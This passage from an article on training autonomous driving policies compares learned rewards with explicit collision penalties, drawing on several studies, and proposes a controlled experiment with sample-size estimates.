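Supporters of hybrids can accept this and still argue for a collision penalty. Scale and closed-loop practice reduce errors, but neither singles out the errors that injure people. BC-SAC's advantage was in the hardest scenes, where the recordings offer the least guidance. DriveIRL doesn't really learn from demonstrations alone, since its designers supplied the time to collision, a safety filter and a rule for discarding unsafe examples. CAT-K uses no such knowledge, and its policy collided in over 4% of scenes.

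A penalty is also simple to state and easy to check. Engineers can confirm from the reward function that a collision always lowers the reward. With a discriminator, they would have to test many collisions and repeat the tests as the discriminator changes during training.

However, an explicit penalty covers only the harms someone thought to list. For example, BC-SAC had lane failures that MGAIL didn't share. Human drivers also avoid many things that rarely appear in a reward function, such as soaking a pedestrian by driving fast through a puddle, stopping across a fire station's exit or running over a fire hose. If recorded drivers slow down for puddles and the policy's inputs include puddles, a learned reward can discourage splashing people even if no engineer considered it.

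This protection is unreliable for the same reasons that discriminators miss small scrapes. The unlisted harm must be noticeable in the inputs, and the policy must cause it often enough in simulation for training to pick up the difference. Damage to fire hoses probably meets neither condition. Designers could add a penalty for each new harm they discover, but they would usually discover it only after a car had caused it, in simulation or on the road.

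### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the effect of a learned reward from that of a penalty. Doing so would require at least three policies with the same network, closed-loop algorithm, recordings and simulated traffic. One would train on a learned reward, one on collision and off-road penalties, and one on both. A fourth should train on a learned reward whose discriminator also receives the distance to the nearest object, to test whether that information makes a penalty unnecessary.

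Several existing comparisons come close to isolating the effect of a collision penalty on driving safety. BC-SAC and MGAIL use different learning algorithms, as do spiced self-play and the imitation model Cornelisse and colleagues compared it with. Peng and colleagues changed only the collision penalty, but they measured how realistic the traffic was rather than how safely a car drove.

Chang and colleagues varied the terms within one algorithm. When the policy was anchored to human driving, adding collision and off-road penalties gave a realism score of 0.74, slightly higher than adding a reward for reaching a goal. They didn't test the anchor without any other reward, and this comparison doesn't include collision rates.

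RAD provides the most direct evidence that an explicit penalty can prevent collisions that a reward based on human driving does not. Its collision ratio more than doubled when Gao and colleagues removed the penalty for hitting moving road users but kept the penalties for leaving the human path. But the remaining penalties are crude because they ignore small departures from the recorded path, so the car can hit many things without triggering them. A good discriminator might be much better at preventing collisions.

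The experiment would have to be larger than most of these. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 3% would require about 5,300 test scenes per policy, over four times as many as in Lu and colleagues' hardest set. Results also vary between training runs. If they varied as much as MGAIL's did on that set, detecting a one-point difference would take about 14 runs of each version, compared with the three that Lu and colleagues used.

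The tests should include both ordinary driving and hard scenes, as well as harms that none of the penalties cover, such as blocking an intersection. If the learned reward with the distance input did as well as the combination, designers could supply the concept of a collision and learn its weight from the recordings. If adding penalties still reduced collisions, someone would also have to choose the size of the penalty, which would affect the results.
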